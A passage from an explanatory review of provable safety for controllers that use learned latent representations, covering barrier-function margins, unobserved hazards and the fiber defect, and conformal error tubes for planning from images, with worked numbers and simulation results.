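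A conformal limit still allows individual runs to fail. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead proves safety for every trajectory that starts in a certain set.

Their proof uses a barrier function $h$ on the latent, which is positive well inside the safe region and falls towards its boundary. The controller must ensure that, according to the latent model,

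$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. So $h$ may fall quickly while it is large, but it must stop falling when it reaches zero.

The real system does not follow the model exactly. Let $\gamma$ be the largest difference, over all states in the region considered, between how the latent really moves and how the model predicts it will move. If $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in the latent, then in reality

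$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h - L\gamma.$$

At $h = -L\gamma/\alpha$ the right-hand side is zero, so $h$ cannot fall below this value.

Suppose the cliff car's latent is its distance to the edge, and $h$ is its distance to a line painted on the road before the edge. If $L$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second and the model's speed prediction is wrong by at most 0.2 m/s, the car can drift up to 0.4 metres past the line. Engineers therefore have to paint the line at least 0.4 metres before the edge.

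This guarantee holds for all time and does not depend on which calibration data were sampled. But it requires $\gamma$ to be a true worst case, which recordings alone cannot establish. The proof also requires that no unsafe state share a latent with any state in the certified set. If an encoder omits the hazard everywhere, every latent may be shared with some unsafe state, and then no state can be certified.

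Lutkus and colleagues tested their approach in simulation by balancing a pole on a cart and preventing two vehicles from colliding. In both tasks, the encoder received a few physical quantities rather than images. For the cart, it compressed four numbers to two.

### A hazard that leaves no trace

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) examines how much an encoder may omit. In its example, a cart must balance a pole without leaving a four-metre track, and the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity. Without friction, the pole's motion does not depend on the cart's position or velocity, so omitting them does not make the latent model less accurate.

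Two simulated runs started with the pole in the same position but the cart in different positions. One cart left the track after 1.8 seconds, and the other left at the opposite end after 9 seconds. The latents, actions and prediction errors were identical in both runs throughout. A filter that becomes more cautious when its predictions fail, like that of Cao and Bansal, would not detect the hazard.

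A simpler system shows why no certificate can exist in such a case. Suppose safety is $1 - w$, where $w$ is a hidden quantity that grows by 50% of its value per second and does not affect the latent. If $w$ starts at 0, it stays there and the system is safe forever. If it starts at 0.1, safety after $t$ seconds is

$$1 - 0.1\,e^{0.5t},$$

which becomes negative after 4.6 seconds and keeps falling. A certificate has to assign each latent a number that is never higher than the true safety. Both runs have the same constant latent, so this number would have to lie below a quantity that falls without limit, and there is no such number.

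The argument depends on all three properties of $w$: the latent does not encode it, it grows on its own, and it can reduce safety without limit. A very cautious certificate would be possible if $w$ could reduce safety only by a limited amount. If $w$ shrank on its own, states with the same latent would not drift far apart.

For these milder cases, Mootz and colleagues add a second margin, the fiber defect. A fiber is the set of all states with the same latent. The designer picks a reference state in each fiber, and the defect $D$ is the most by which the safety of any other reachable state in the fiber falls below that of the reference. If the barrier function never overstates the safety of the reference states, true safety stays above

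$$-\left(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha} + D\right).$$

If the cliff car's encoder gives the same latent to positions up to 1.5 metres apart, and the reference is the position furthest from the edge, the line has to be 1.9 metres from the edge instead of 0.4. The designer also has to check that the controller still satisfies the barrier condition at the new line.

For linear systems, they give a test for whether $D$ is finite, subject to some technical conditions. The test requires that safety not depend on any hidden component that grows by itself. An engineer can check this before training, but needs the system's equations, which a learned model is supposed to make unnecessary.

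A test with the cart and pole compared 30 plain encoders with 30 that were also trained so that another part of the model could read off the cart's position. The typical estimated defect was 0.80 for the plain encoders and 0.03 for the others, or about 1.6 metres and 6 centimetres of track. The two margins used up the entire track with every plain encoder, so the bound could not certify any position, but they left a usable stretch with 29 of the 30 encoders trained on position. The model error did not reflect this difference and was slightly larger on average for the encoders trained on position.

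All but one of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track in practice, so an encoder without a usable certificate is not necessarily dangerous. The test does not certify the better encoders either, because both margins were estimated from samples. The better encoders also received the true physical state, and their extra training task used the cart's true position.

### Planning from pixels

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) starts from images. An encoder compresses each image into a latent of 5 to 48 numbers, and a learned model predicts the next latent. A network trained on labelled images classifies each latent by whether it breaks the safety rule. The researchers generated the labelled images in a simulator with the rule built in, so the robot did not have to cause accidents.

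They use conformal calibration to find out how wrong the model's predictions can be. If $e$ is the difference between the actual and the predicted next latent, its score is

$$e^\top \Sigma^{-1} e,$$

where $\Sigma$ is a learned matrix that describes how large the errors tend to be in each direction. For a plan of $T$ steps with a permitted failure probability $\delta$, each step gets an allowance of $\delta/T$. With 15 steps and a total of 10%, for example, this is 0.67% per step and requires at least 149 calibration transitions. The chance that any of the 15 errors is larger than expected is then at most 10%.

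The planner calculates a tube around its plan that contains every latent that errors of the permitted size could produce. It accepts a plan only if the whole tube satisfies the safety rule and stays in the region covered by the calibration data. According to the main theorem, the real latents then stay inside the tube for all $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$.

This guarantee covers a whole plan, not just a single action, but it holds only on average over draws of the calibration data and new runs. It assumes that prediction errors while the robot follows its plan are exchangeable with those in the calibration data. Nath and colleagues try to ensure this with varied recordings, but the planner may still exploit its model's errors, as a policy trained in imagination can. The proof also treats the learned dynamics as linear around the plan without bounding the resulting error.

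Most importantly, the theorem applies only to latent states. The network that recognises violations uses its own calibrated threshold, and the theorem does not account for that threshold's errors. If the encoder omitted an obstacle, the robot could hit it while the latent state stayed inside the tube.

The safety tests used three simulated tasks with 35 combinations of start and goal. A two-jointed arm had to respect a limit on one joint, a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 centimetres, and two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. The table gives the share of runs without a violation:

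| Method | Arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with error margins | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Same planner without error margins | 100% | 31% | 69% |
| Latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| Planner without safety rule | 0% | 0% | 54% |

The first two rows are the most informative comparison because they show that the error margins made a large difference on the cube and the rope. The latent safety filter's low scores may partly reflect how well the researchers trained it for these tasks. Even with no violations in 35 runs, the violation rate could be up to 8% at 95% confidence. The researchers also moved a rope with two real robot arms, but they ran the planner without its safety constraints in that test.
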